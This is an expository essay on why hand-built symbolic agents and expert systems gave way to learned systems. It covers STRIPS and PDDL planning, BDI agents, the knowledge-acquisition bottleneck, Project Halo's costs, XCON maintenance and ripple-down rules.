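# Why hand-built world models and explicit goals gave way to learned systems

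## Symbolic agents with explicit goals, and how the field moved away from them

A symbolic agent is a program that decides what to do by reasoning with statements people can read, such as "the truck is in Paris". Between the 1970s and the 1990s, many AI researchers built these agents by writing the goal as a formula and hand-coding a model of the world that the program used to predict the effects of its actions. Most of the field later moved to systems that learn from data and often contain no goal in a form people can read.

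The move away from symbolic agents is usually explained by the work of collecting knowledge by hand and keeping it correct, the difficulty of handling change and exceptions in logic, and programs that failed on unforeseen cases or ran out of time on large ones. But symbolic planning programs also did useful work in military and industrial settings, and any account of the decline has to include that.

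An explicit goal is a formula or data structure that people can read and change, stored separately from the parts of the system that pursue it. A world model is whatever a system uses to predict the effects of its actions, whether a person wrote it or a network learned it.

### The truck and the parcel

Suppose a truck has to take a parcel from Paris to London. Planning researchers still introduce their subject this way, as Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) do in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. The usual method for solving such a problem goes back to STRIPS, a program written at the Stanford Research Institute for a robot that pushed boxes between rooms. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, described each situation as a set of logical formulas. For the truck, three facts will do:

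- at(truck, Paris)
- at(parcel, Paris)
- road(Paris, London)

A set of facts like this is called a state. The words *at* and *road* are predicates, which name properties and relations. The first two facts are fluents, meaning their truth can change over time, while the fact about the road stays fixed. Most planners today treat any fact missing from the set as false.

The goal is also a formula, in this example at(parcel, London). Fikes and Nilsson turned the instruction "Get Boxes B and C to Location a" into AT(B, a) ∧ AT(C, a), where ∧ means "and".

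An operator describes an action by its preconditions, which must hold beforehand, and its effects, a list of facts to delete and a list to add. In Fikes and Nilsson's version, the robot can push a box from one spot to another only if the robot and the box are both at the first spot. The operator deletes those two facts and adds the facts that the robot and the box are at the second spot.

Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, gave planning a common notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language, for a competition between planners that year. In PDDL the truck's drive operator looks like this:

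```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (road ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (not (at ?t ?from)) (at ?t ?to)))
```

Words with a question mark are variables, which the planner fills in with particular trucks and cities. PDDL has no separate delete list, so an effect marked *not* does that job, and facts the effect leaves out stay as they were. Meneguzzi, Pereira and Oren (2025), in *Generalised BDI Planning*, give the rule for applying an operator *a* to a state *S* in one line:

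S′ = (S ∪ add(a)) \ del(a), provided every fact in pre(a) holds in S.

The planner first adds the facts on the action's add list, then removes those on its delete list. The order matters in the odd case where the truck drives from Paris to Paris. The same fact is then on both lists, so it is added and immediately removed, leaving the model with no location for the truck. The road precondition prevents this as long as nobody enters a road from Paris to itself. Ghallab and colleagues ruled out a pointless move in their own example of a briefcase that travels between home and office by adding a precondition that the two places differ. Hand-written models contain many small decisions like this.

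Two more operators complete the domain. *Load* requires truck and parcel to be in the same city, deletes the parcel's location and adds that the parcel is in the truck. *Unload* requires the parcel to be in the truck, and reverses the change in whatever city the truck has reached. A plan is a sequence of operators that leads from the initial state to one in which the goal formula is true:

| Step | Deleted | Added | State afterwards |
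|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | at(truck, Paris), at(parcel, Paris), road(Paris, London) |
| Load in Paris | at(parcel, Paris) | in(parcel, truck) | at(truck, Paris), in(parcel, truck), road(Paris, London) |
| Drive to London | at(truck, Paris) | at(truck, London) | at(truck, London), in(parcel, truck), road(Paris, London) |
| Unload in London | in(parcel, truck) | at(parcel, London) | at(truck, London), at(parcel, London), road(Paris, London) |

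While the parcel is on board, the model records no city for it. This modelling choice is convenient because *drive* need not mention the cargo. Ghallab and colleagues chose differently for the briefcase. Objects inside it keep their own locations, and the operator that moves the briefcase has an extra clause that moves its contents too. Either choice works, but every other operator in the domain has to be consistent with it.

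A planner is a program that searches for such a sequence. STRIPS began by trying to prove the goal from the current state. When the proof failed, it looked for an operator whose added facts would let the proof continue, here *unload* in London, and took that operator's preconditions as new subgoals. The truck must be in London and the parcel must be in the truck. *Drive* achieves the first and *load* the second, but the planner has to try more than one order, because if the truck drives before anyone loads it, it arrives empty and the model has no road back.

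The goal is separate from all this. To have the truck return to Paris afterwards, someone adds at(truck, Paris) to the goal and a return road to the state, and the same planner with the same three operators finds a four-step plan. But nobody can ask for the parcel to arrive dry, because the model has no predicate for wetness. The predicates and objects available for stating goals make up the goal vocabulary, which is small here.

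Ghallab and colleagues meant PDDL to express only the "physics" of a domain. They left out advice about which actions suit which goals, although they expected most planners to need some. In practice, then, a person might have to write this advice as well as the operators.

Shakey, the robot for which Fikes and Nilsson wrote STRIPS, often ended a step in a state the planner had not predicted. *STRIPS, a retrospective* (1993) describes the monitor they wrote to handle this. After each step, the monitor first checked whether the goal had been met, then worked backwards through the plan to find a point from which the remaining steps would still succeed. In the parcel example, such a monitor would stop the plan if the parcel were already in London, and would repeat the loading step if it had failed. Fikes and Nilsson also note that STRIPS assumed actions happened one at a time, took no time, and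 were the only source of change. Even so, most research on automatic planning built on STRIPS for many years.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Many researchers turned to the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent for surroundings that change while a program is still deciding. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) gives it three data structures: beliefs, which record the likely state of the world; desires, which are objectives and may conflict; and intentions, which are the courses of action it has committed to. The program runs in a loop, reading new events, choosing among the plans that fit them, carrying out a step, and dropping goals that it has achieved or can no longer achieve. Most BDI agents choose from a library of plans that a programmer wrote in advance, instead of searching for plans as STRIPS did. Each plan has a triggering event and a condition for its use, so a delivery agent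 would have a ready-made plan to load, drive and unload. Meneguzzi and colleagues trace this practice to the weakness of planners when the first BDI systems appeared, and say that writing the libraries is often a heavy burden on the designer. The approach could still handle demanding work. Rao and Georgeff's example is OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data. It ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once, one for each arriving aircraft and a few for overall tasks such as sequencing.

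Only some BDI agents have goals in the sense that a planner does. De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan (2020) point out in *BDI Agent Architectures* that several of the main BDI languages treat a goal as something to do, and only some languages treat it as a state of affairs to bring about. If somebody else has already taken a parcel to London, an agent whose goal is the formula at(parcel, London) drops that goal, but an agent whose goal is the task "deliver the parcel" will generally carry on, because the task's name doesn't define success.

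### Why expert systems count as evidence

Much of the record on hand-written knowledge comes from a different kind of program, the expert system, which applies rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) discuss two well-known examples, Mycin and R1, later called XCON. Mycin diagnosed diseases and prescribed treatment. The Digital Equipment Corporation used R1 to check whether a customer's computer order was complete and to work out how the parts fitted together.

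These programs are relevant to planning agents because both depend on knowledge that somebody had to extract, write down and correct. They also represent that knowledge in similar ways. Looking back, Fikes and Nilsson wrote a STRIPS operator as an if-then rule that retracts the deletions and asserts the additions if the preconditions hold. They also noted that many rule interpreters years later used essentially the same method as STRIPS to find relevant operators. Getting a dispatcher to explain how parcels go onto trucks should take about as much work for either kind of program.

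The inference is weaker for goals. Mycin linked symptoms to diseases, but Bobrow and colleagues stress that it had no model of how a disease causes symptoms or how a treatment helps to cure the disease. It therefore could not predict the result of a treatment as a planner predicts the result of driving to London. Their sample rule from R1 fires when the program is fitting modules into a cabinet and has chosen one to try, and it moves the program on to checking panel space. The rule marks a stage in a procedure and does not describe a correctly finished computer. Many rule bases likewise contained no explicit goal.

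Some expert systems did have explicit goals. Pride, a Xerox system for designing the paper path in copiers, stored design goals as objects, with methods for reaching them and constraints to check. One constraint required a roller to be at least 1.2 times as wide as its partner. But when a rule base without goals proved too expensive to maintain, that was evidence against writing knowledge by hand, not against storing a goal as a formula.

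### From STRIPS to language models

Nilsson and Fikes first described the program in *STRIPS*, a technical note from October 1970, and presented it at a conference in London in September 1971. Britain soon cut funding for AI research, after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973, and DARPA, the American defence research agency, reduced its academic grants in 1973 and 1974. Popular histories call this period the first AI winter. The historian Thomas Haigh rejects the label in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a column for Communications of the ACM, arguing that AI research grew steadily through the 1970s and that the real winter came in the late 1980s.

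The expert-system boom came between those dates. Work on R1 began in 1978, and governments and companies invested heavily in the field in the 1980s. The market for Lisp machines, specialised computers for AI software, collapsed in 1987. The following year the Strategic Computing Initiative, an American military programme, cancelled new spending on AI, and during the 1990s companies abandoned many of their expert systems. In *Implications for AI Research*, Senator observes that a commercial bust also reduces research funding and changes what researchers choose to study. Some of the decline may therefore have had little to do with technical faults.

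Planning research continued after the expert-system business collapsed. The Sydney trials were under way in 1995, and PDDL and its competition arrived in 1998, a decade after the crash. Knowledge-based systems lost ground in AI research as a whole a little later. In *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, Hao (2019) studied AI papers on the preprint server arXiv and found that the largest shift was away from these systems, by the early 2000s. Among the hundred most frequent words, those tied to such systems, including "logic", "constraint" and "rule", declined most steeply. arXiv holds only a fraction of each year's work, so the count is better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size.

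The move away from symbolic agents began without neural networks, in a turn towards probability that Haigh describes in a later column for Communications of the ACM. Deep learning, which trains networks of many layers, took over after 2012, when researchers around Geoffrey Hinton showed how much more powerful graphics processors could make such networks. Large language models followed.

These models can now solve planning problems themselves. Corrêa and colleagues tested language models on 360 new planning tasks in eight domains. GPT-3.5 solved none of them, GPT-5 solved 205, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, against 234 for the best conventional planner in the comparison. The language models used vastly more computing power than the planners, which ran on a single processor core. Each model still received its task in PDDL, with hand-written operators and a goal formula, and a separate program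 checked every plan against them. Learning had replaced the search for a plan, but the world model and the goal were as explicit as they had been in 1971.

Symbolic research shrank as a share of the field and became less ambitious, but the older designs remain in use. Many researchers of the 1960s and 1970s expected symbolic methods to lead to general machine intelligence, a hope that now rests mostly on learned systems. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026) counts BDI among the major models for building agents in both universities and industry, though this is the judgement of specialists in the method, given without figures. In *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, Agiollo and Omicini (2025) report dozens of new frameworks a year that add machine learning to BDI agents. They also complain that designers who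 build agents around popular learned models increasingly ignore notions such as belief and goal.

### Fundamental and contingent causes

A cause of the move away from symbolic agents is fundamental if it would persist for any finite model of an open world, where things can turn up that the model has no terms for. It is contingent if better tools, data or methods can remove it. Suppose a specialist needs a week to write the truck's operators. If a program could draft equally good ones from the haulier's records in a minute, the week of work was a contingent obstacle. A strike at the port, which no precondition covers, is a harder case. Someone can add strikes to the model, but the next delay may come from something else that nobody listed.

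Errors can have a fundamental cause without being a serious problem. A haulage company can tolerate a model that goes wrong once in ten thousand deliveries, and the error rate may depend a good deal on tools and data.

A trained network is also a finite model, so any fundamental problem with finite models applies to learned systems too and cannot by itself explain why researchers came to prefer them. One would also have to show that learned models suffer less from the problem or take less effort to correct.

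## The cost of getting expert knowledge into a program

Researchers who built expert systems in the 1970s soon saw collecting knowledge as their main obstacle. Edward Feigenbaum, whose group at Stanford wrote several of the first such programs, gave the best-known statement of the problem. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), he called acquiring knowledge about a field "the bottleneck problem in the building of applications-oriented intelligent agents". Later writers shortened this to the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck".

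Feigenbaum came to believe that a program's performance depends far more on how much specialist knowledge it holds than on its method of reasoning. Part of his evidence was DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from instrument readings. For one compound, the rules for the mass spectrometer alone would have left more than 1.25 million candidate structures. When the group added rules for another instrument, only the correct structure remained. But Feigenbaum also argued that much of what specialists know is in no textbook. They rely on good guesses and habits of practice, and the specialist "knows more than he is aware of knowing". If both points hold, a better reasoning program won't help much, and every new field needs its own long collaboration with a specialist.

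Feigenbaum's group was already trying to get around this bottleneck. They mentioned it when explaining why they wrote Meta-DENDRAL, a program that inferred rules of mass spectrometry from the spectra of known molecules. In some tests it recreated rules that the group had earlier collected from chemists. For one family of complex ring-shaped molecules, it found rules that chemists had not fully worked out. The program learned these rules from data, but people still decided what form the rules could take.

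### From interviews to working rules

Usually, a knowledge engineer interviewed a specialist and wrote the program's rules. Before writing any rules, they had to settle on a vocabulary. In the parcel example, they had to decide whether parcels have weights and whether a truck can be full. The engineer made these choices while still learning the field, and a bad choice was hard to correct because later rules depended on it. Nwana, Paton and colleagues (1991), in *Facilitating the Development of Knowledge Based Systems*, complain that engineers often hurried through this stage and started programming without an adequate description of the field. They partly blame software tools that required engineers to enter knowledge in the form the finished program would use.

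Interviewing is slow partly because different methods bring out different kinds of knowledge. A dispatcher who thinks aloud while planning a day's deliveries will mostly reveal procedures, while one who sorts cards into piles will mostly reveal categories. In the repertory grid, a method from psychotherapy, the specialist names a set of items, such as possible engine faults, and rates each on scales such as sudden to gradual. Nwana and colleagues found little in the literature to help engineers choose between such methods.

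The specialist's own account can also mislead. Neale (1988) warns in *First generation expert systems* that builders often put too much trust in textbooks and in experts' accounts of how they solve problems. A dispatcher might say that trucks always take the shortest route, yet keep them away from one depot on Fridays without ever having put the habit into words. Feigenbaum thought an engineer could uncover such habits by taking the specialist through many specific cases. In the 1980s Tom Gruber, then a graduate student, tried to automate this work. His program followed experts through a task and then asked them to justify their decisions, according to *Knowledge Acquisition*, a page on his website. In one experiment it interviewed a heart surgeon about treating a patient.

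The engineer then has to turn what the specialist said into something a program can apply. Feigenbaum gives an example from PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests. One of its rules suggests emphysema, with a confidence of 0.9, if four conditions hold, including that the patient's total lung capacity is at least 110 per cent of the predicted value. A doctor might say that the lungs look overinflated, but the rule needs a named measurement and a threshold. A planning operator needs the same precision about things a dispatcher would think too obvious to mention, such as that the truck has to be where the parcel is before anyone can load it.

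After testing, engineers and specialists usually have to return to the earlier stages. PUFF's engineers used 100 cases to arrive at 55 rules, adding rules and then running further cases. The gaps, contradictions and wrong diagnoses they found sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated the specialist, because the wrong diagnoses followed logically from the rules as written. On 150 new cases, roughly 90 to 100 per cent of the finished program's diagnoses matched the specialist's, depending on the disease and how exact a match the engineers required.

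Feigenbaum's group also had a program for this kind of repair, called TEIRESIAS. When Mycin made a wrong diagnosis, TEIRESIAS could lead a doctor back through the chain of reasoning to the faulty rule. According to Nwana and colleagues, the doctors it was meant for never used it, largely because they would have had to understand how expert systems work.

PUFF's 55 rules about lung testing took less than 50 hours of the specialist's time, or under an hour per rule. Feigenbaum counted the engineers' effort in weeks, so formalising and testing the rules probably took longer than talking to the specialist. The engineers also saved some work by reusing Mycin's reasoning program without its rules about infections. Lung testing is a narrow field with numerical data, and few specialists' jobs are as easy to reduce to 55 rules.

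### The Project Halo pilot

Unlike PUFF, whose rules were in no textbook, Project Halo started from published knowledge, so it helps show how much of the effort comes from specialists' unspoken habits. Vulcan, a company owned by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, wanted a "Digital Aristotle", a program that could answer new questions across the sciences. In 2002 it began a six-month pilot, whose results appeared in 2004. According to the UT-Austin Knowledge Systems Group's *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems*, the task was to build a knowledge base in four months that could do well in an Advanced Placement chemistry exam, which American school students take for university credit.

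Vulcan hired three teams. SRI International led one, with Boeing and the University of Texas at Austin. The others came from Ontoprise and from Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, a very large hand-built store of general knowledge. Each team received 70 pages of a chemistry textbook and 50 sample questions. Vulcan chose chemistry partly because those pages needed little understanding of diagrams and no reasoning about uncertainty.

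The teams worked differently. At SRI, four chemists condensed the 70 pages into a 35-page summary, tracing the reasoning backwards from each conclusion to make it easier for engineers to encode. The engineers then wrote about 150 laws and 65 terms, and ran many tests every day. Ontoprise's engineers learned the chemistry themselves, mostly from the textbook's worked examples. Their first version covered about 30 per cent of Vulcan's sample questions, and they revised it until it covered about 70 per cent. Cycorp's engineers began with the general principles in the text and had to redo a good deal of their work when they turned to the questions.

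After four months Vulcan locked the programs on its own servers and released an exam of 100 new questions. Half were multiple choice and half asked for written answers, many of them in several parts. The programs could not read English, so the teams had two weeks to translate the questions into their formal languages. A committee checked that the translations neither omitted nor added details. Three chemistry professors then marked all three exams, giving each of 168 parts one mark for correctness and another for the explanation.

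Most of the correctness scores were above 40 per cent. Vulcan compared this to a grade of 3 out of 5, close to the human average of 2.82. The comparison is generous, because people had translated the questions and it holds only if SRI's program would have done as well on the rest of the syllabus. Even so, the programs did better than Vulcan expected on an exam it had designed to expose the technology's weaknesses.

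Explanations scored lower, and some of Cycorp's ran to more than 16 pages. One marker said that a sufficient explanation never needed more than half a page. Explaining answers also added work. Ontoprise wrote 345 rules to find its answers and another 138 just to explain them.

The teams then looked for the cause of every lost mark. Many failures were modelling errors, in which an engineer had written down the wrong knowledge, missed an assumption that chemists make, or chosen the wrong level of abstraction. SRI, the only team with chemists writing alongside the engineers, had the best overall score by a small margin, and the other teams said they would bring in chemists if they did it again. Comparing three teams that used different software is weak evidence that the chemists helped, but the failure analysis also suggests that engineers who did not know chemistry needed more than the textbook.

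Other failures had little to do with missing facts. For example, all three programs failed a question about the difference between the small 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 written in front of the formula. They had enough information to answer it but no method for comparing the two. Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times the size of the others, and the company could not show that the extra knowledge had helped.

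The organisers estimated that each team had spent about $10,000 a page, or some $700,000 on the 70 pages. This is a rough total divided by the number of pages, with no breakdown of the spending. Besides encoding the chemistry, the teams wrote test suites and rules for explanations, and translated the exam. The estimate presumably excludes the years that SRI and Cycorp had already spent on their libraries of general concepts. It is therefore a poor guide to the cost of adding a page once the software and vocabulary were in place. But because the chemistry was already in print, most of the money must have paid for interpreting, formalising and testing, and very little for drawing out knowledge that only specialists had.

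### Scientists who enter the knowledge themselves

Vulcan next tried to do without the knowledge engineers. *Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010) describes the resulting system, AURA, which SRI built with the University of Texas and Boeing. A scientist with a graduate degree takes 20 hours of training and then enters knowledge by drawing boxes and arrows. To record that a eukaryotic cell has a nucleus, a biologist draws an arrow labelled "has-part" from the cell box to the nucleus box, and AURA turns the drawing into logic. Another person, with four hours of training, asks questions in simplified English.

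AURA moved most of the writing to the scientists, but engineers still built in advance the library of general concepts that every author started from, and they controlled the list of relations. A biologist who needed a new kind of relation had to ask the engineers for it.

Vulcan hired another company, BBN, to run an independent evaluation in 2008 and 2009. It covered 44 pages of biology, 67 of chemistry and 78 of physics. Scientists who had worked with AURA's developers for months wrote one knowledge base for each subject. These answered more than 70 per cent of the questions the scientists had seen while writing them. On the full set of new questions, the biology score fell to 47 per cent and the chemistry score to 18. For physics, Gunning and colleagues give 36 per cent in their chart and more than 40 in their text. They explain that the chemist had fitted the knowledge base too closely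 to the known questions, and that AURA offered no way to enter procedures.

The evaluation also recorded how long people spent, which is rare in this literature. The University of Colorado at Denver recruited nine people, mostly graduate students and graduates, who had never used AURA, and each had about 120 hours to enter knowledge. A follow-up in biology used different time limits. The scores below are for 50 new questions that BBN and SRI had picked to suit AURA's abilities, so they are higher than scores on the full set would be.

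| Author of the biology knowledge base | Hours | Hours per page | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced AURA user | about 600 | 13.6 | 76% |
| Experienced AURA user with a time limit | 120 | 2.7 | 60% |
| Newly trained author | 120 | 2.7 | 21% |
| Same new author with more time | 300 | 6.8 | 60% |

Practice seems to have mattered a great deal. The experienced user reached in 120 hours what took the newcomer 300, though the newcomer was one of the better new authors and the experienced user had probably encoded the same pages before. The newcomer said the extra time had given her a much better understanding of AURA and of her own knowledge base. Three biologists in India, trained by people from outside SRI, later encoded the same biology together. Their knowledge base scored 75 per cent on the full set of new questions, against 47 per cent for the one by SRI's own biologist.

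All these scores depended on human help. The people asking the questions knew the right answers, so they could tell when a rewording had worked. They also split each multiple-choice question into separate questions and had to describe any diagrams in words.

Mark Greaves, who directed Vulcan's work on knowledge systems, made a much bolder claim about cost. According to Xconomy's article *Vulcan's "Digital Aristotle" Moves Toward Vision of Computers that Answer Scientific Questions*, he said the price had fallen from $10,000 a page to $100, with better performance. He was referring to an experiment completed in 2006, in which students entered the knowledge and the system answered about 40 per cent of exam questions in three sciences. The experiment covered more subjects than the pilot, but its score was hardly higher, since Gunning and colleagues put the pilot's results at between 30 and 50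 per cent.

The hours recorded in the later evaluation can be used to check the figure of $100 a page. At 2.7 hours a page, $100 would pay an author about $37 an hour, which is plausible for a graduate student. But with 2.7 hours a page the newcomer scored only 21 per cent, even on questions chosen to suit AURA. The best score in the table took 13.6 hours a page, and at that pace $100 would come to less than $8 an hour. The $100 must be the cost of an extra page after somebody else has paid for the software, the library and the training. Comparing it with the whole cost of the pilot exaggerates the saving, though some of the saving was surely real, because scientists were now doing work that had needed engineers.

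### How far the figures apply to planning models

None of these figures comes from a planning model, and published timings for writing operators are much rarer than timings for rules. The nearest comparison is OPAL, a program described by Nwana and colleagues that let cancer specialists enter new treatment plans by filling in forms and drawing flowcharts. The plans went into ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised doctors on therapy. Specialists with little experience of computers used OPAL successfully, but only because engineers had already worked out what a treatment plan consists of, including the drugs, tests and toxic reactions it could mention. Similarly, in planning, someone who already has the truck domain can describe a new delivery in a few lines of PDDL, but whoever first writes *load* and *unload* has to invent the terms.

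Some of the quickest methods for collecting rules would be little use for collecting planning operators, which mostly state what an action causes. At Boeing, a program based on repertory grids produced more than 500 prototype knowledge bases in three years, typically in less than two hours each. Nwana and colleagues note that it could only collect simple classifications and had trouble with causes and procedures. AURA had a related limit, since it could describe the stages of cell division but could not simulate them. A planner needs that ability because it has to work out the state after every step.

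Operators may be easier to write in other ways. A PUFF rule records a specialist's judgement, which may be hard to put into words, while the operator *drive* records that a truck moves from one city to another, which anyone can check by watching the truck. Unspoken expertise matters more for the plan libraries of BDI agents and for advice about which actions are worth trying, which Ghallab and colleagues left out of PDDL. How long a planning model takes to write probably depends on how much of this advice the planner needs. Language models can now draft some of the operators.

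### Whether the bottleneck was overstated

Some researchers doubted the bottleneck while expert systems were still popular. Cullen and Bryman argued from a survey in 1988 that other writers had overstated it. Nwana and colleagues cite a British survey from the following year, by O'Neill and Morris, in which developers did not regard getting knowledge out of the expert as a problem in itself. Their difficulty came afterwards, in making sense of the material, organising it and representing it in the program. Nwana and colleagues saw the same difficulty in programs about legislation, where all the source material is written.

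A survey of developers may miss the hardest fields, because companies tend to start projects where a cooperative specialist is available and the task looks manageable. But the Halo pilot supports the developers' view, because it was expensive even though the knowledge was in a textbook. Their objection is convincing if the bottleneck means getting specialists to reveal what they know. It is much weaker against the wider claim that building the knowledge base is expensive, since the cost may come later, when the engineer has a pile of notes and no agreed way to represent them.

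William Clancey, who had worked on expert systems for many years, objected to the bottleneck metaphor because it suggests that a stock of finished concepts has to pass through a narrow channel. In his view, which Nwana and colleagues share, specialists have no such stock. Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, makes a similar point about the word "transfer" and suggests that expertise may lie partly in how a specialist responds to a situation. PUFF fits this view, since its rules became accurate only after its specialist had reacted to wrong diagnoses. If Clancey is right, faster interview methods will save less time than their inventors hoped, because the specialist and the engineer are working out the concepts as they go.

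It is also unclear how much the effort of acquiring expert knowledge held expert systems back. On his website, Gruber names this bottleneck as the main reason they did not spread, and adds that businesses preferred databases, which were easier to build and maintain. Gaines agrees that the large-scale copying of human expertise promised in the 1980s never happened, but says the industry stayed small because ordinary business software absorbed many of the techniques and the web gave people a cheaper way to reach human experts. Some companies still found expert systems worth paying for. At a fermentation plant owned by the drug company Eli Lilly, one took over part of the job of a specialist named Phil, saving him 40 hours a month. The system, which staff called "Phil in a box", still paged Phil or an assistant whenever it found a problem or its conclusion was uncertain.

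## The cost of keeping a knowledge base correct

A knowledge base needs correcting for as long as people use it, because products change and specialists keep finding wrong answers. In *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), Polit judged this upkeep to be probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC had learned this from its configuration program R1, by then called XCON.

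### How one rule disturbs another

Programs like XCON keep the facts of the current case in a shared store. A rule can fire when the facts match its conditions, and firing it adds, changes or deletes facts, which may allow other rules to fire or stop them from firing. A made-up rule in XCON's style, from the University of Texas' *OPS-5 Rules*, goes roughly like this:

- If the current task is to give a cabinet a power supply,
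- and the cabinet's value for amps is above 5,
- and it has more than 7 units of free space,
- then add a power supply of type PS101, reduce the free space by 7, end this task and start the task of choosing a power cord.

Suppose an engineer later adds a rule that puts a 4-unit fan in the cabinet. If that rule fires first in a cabinet with 10 units free, only 6 remain, so the power-supply rule no longer fires and the power-cord task never starts. Nobody has edited the power-supply rule, and the system still configures larger cabinets correctly, so the fault may go unnoticed until a customer orders a small one.

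Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987), in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, worked out how to find the rules that a change might affect. Their system turned astronomers' requests into the details needed to plan and schedule observations. Eight months after it went into use, a programmer with little experience of it took over from its main author. They say that one rule feeds another if it can create a fact that matches one of the other's conditions. For example, one rule proposed merging two exposures, and others deleted such proposals in certain cases, such as when the first exposure only served to locate the target. Adding another rule that deletes these proposals can affect every rule that needs one, even if those rules are in different files.

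They also proposed a measure of how tightly a rule base hangs together:

coupling = (number of feeding links) / n², where n is the number of rules.

If any rule could interfere with any other, a base of 750 rules would have 562,500 possible links, and one of 6,200 rules would have about 38 million. Real rule bases are much sparser. McDermott (1980) reports that in R1, an average of about three rules could fire immediately after any given rule. That makes about 2,000 links among 666 rules, less than half a per cent of those possible. This count leaves out links in which one rule creates a fact that another uses much later. R1 also fired rules about 1,056 times on a typical order, so an early mistake had many chances to spread.

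### XCON's growth

John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, built the first version in about three months of work. It had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. In *The Formative Years*, McDermott recalls with some surprise that handling special situations took twice as much knowledge again.

| Date | Rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype |
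| September 1979 | 750 | Ready for testing at DEC |
| June 1980 | 500 | After a rewrite |
| December 1980 | 850 | In all DEC's American assembly plants |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Covers all VAX-11 computers made in the United States |
| 1987 | 6,200 | A second rewrite under way |

In late 1979 six specialists checked the program's work on 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. DEC expected the program to get at least 90 per cent of orders right before long. But between May and December 1980 staff filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders. The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong rules, missing rules, wrong component descriptions, mistakes in the input, and correct results that staff had misunderstood. Only the first two groups concerned the configuration knowledge itself, which suggests a fault in the rules on roughly one order in six.

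The 1980 rewrite of R1 took four months of work. Many additions had left the rules repetitive, and in places many special rules did the job of one general rule. Fixing this removed about 150 rules. McDermott also deleted about 100 rules that tested whether the program had achieved the goal of a subtask. These rules came closest to stating R1's goals, but they were unnecessary because there was nothing left to do once no other rule for the subtask applied. Removing them helped make R1 easier to maintain.

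McDermott found that new abilities were easy to add to R1. Adding about 100 rules for customers' special requirements involved almost no change to the existing ones. But people found the rules harder to understand as the collection grew, and he expected R1 to need more than one rewrite.

*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that by 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules, and that about half of them changed every year, or around 60 a week. The program still performed well but was becoming harder to change. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) attributes much of this difficulty to rules whose function nobody had clearly specified. A maintainer had to work out what such a rule was for before changing it.

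DEC designed a new rule language, RIME, to make maintenance easier, and started writing XCON's successor in it. It also divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise, since the products had become too complex for one person to know. Soloway and colleagues judged RIME's potential while DEC was still writing the successor, so they could not measure how much work it saved in the long run.

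XCON was nevertheless worth its upkeep. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, which gives no breakdown of the saving. The group DEC set up in 1980 to run the program had twelve people. Even 120 people at $100,000 each would have cost $12 million a year, about half the estimated saving.

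Much of this maintenance came from changes in the business and would have been necessary with any kind of program. In *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) report that knowledge about some of the telephone equipment their company, AT&T, sold changed almost as fast as XCON's product knowledge. A learned system would need new data whenever the products changed, just as XCON needed new rules.

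The way people write down the knowledge still affects how much work each change takes. AT&T's program, PROSE, kept nearly all its product knowledge in one module of descriptions and constraints, which the software checked for contradictions. For example, one kind of shelf has seven slots for two types of circuit pack, so the number of one type can't exceed seven minus the number of the other. Unlike the power-supply rule, this constraint describes only the product, not tasks or the order of steps. Wright and colleagues report, without giving figures, that the checks made maintenance much easier. PDDL operators likewise leave out advice about what to do next, which should make them easier to maintain than XCON's rules.

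### Ripple-down rules

Researchers at the Garvan Institute in Sydney had trouble maintaining GARVAN-ES1, an expert system that interpreted thyroid tests, so they developed a different way of adding rules. Specialists often struggle to state general rules, but they can usually justify a particular decision to a colleague. *Ripple Down Rules*, a set of slides on the method from the University of New South Wales, describes how to build a whole rule base from such justifications.

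In its simplest form, the method gives one answer per case and works like this:

1. The program starts at a default rule, which applies to every case.
2. If a rule's conditions hold, the program notes the rule's answer and follows its "except" link. Otherwise it follows the "if not" link.
3. When it finds no further rule, it gives the last answer it noted.
4. A specialist who disagrees enters the right answer and selects the features of the case that justify it.
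5. The program compares these features with the case stored beside the rule that gave the wrong answer. If the stored case has them too, the specialist must choose another feature that tells the two cases apart.
6. The program attaches the new rule at the point where it ran out of rules, and stores the new case with it.

Suppose a haulier wants a program to choose a vehicle for each parcel. The default is a van, and the case stored with it is a 40 kg box of clothes. The dispatcher then sees 90 kg of books assigned to a van, corrects this to a truck, and gives the weight as the reason. The program later assigns 95 kg of vaccine to an ordinary truck, but the dispatcher wants a chilled vehicle. Weight doesn't distinguish the vaccine from the books, which were also heavy, so the dispatcher selects "needs cooling" as the reason.

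| Rule | When the program reaches it | Condition | Answer | Stored case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always | None | Van | 40 kg of clothes |
| 1 | After rule 0 | Over 80 kg | Truck | 90 kg of books |
| 2 | If rule 1 applies | Needs cooling | Chilled vehicle | 95 kg of vaccine |
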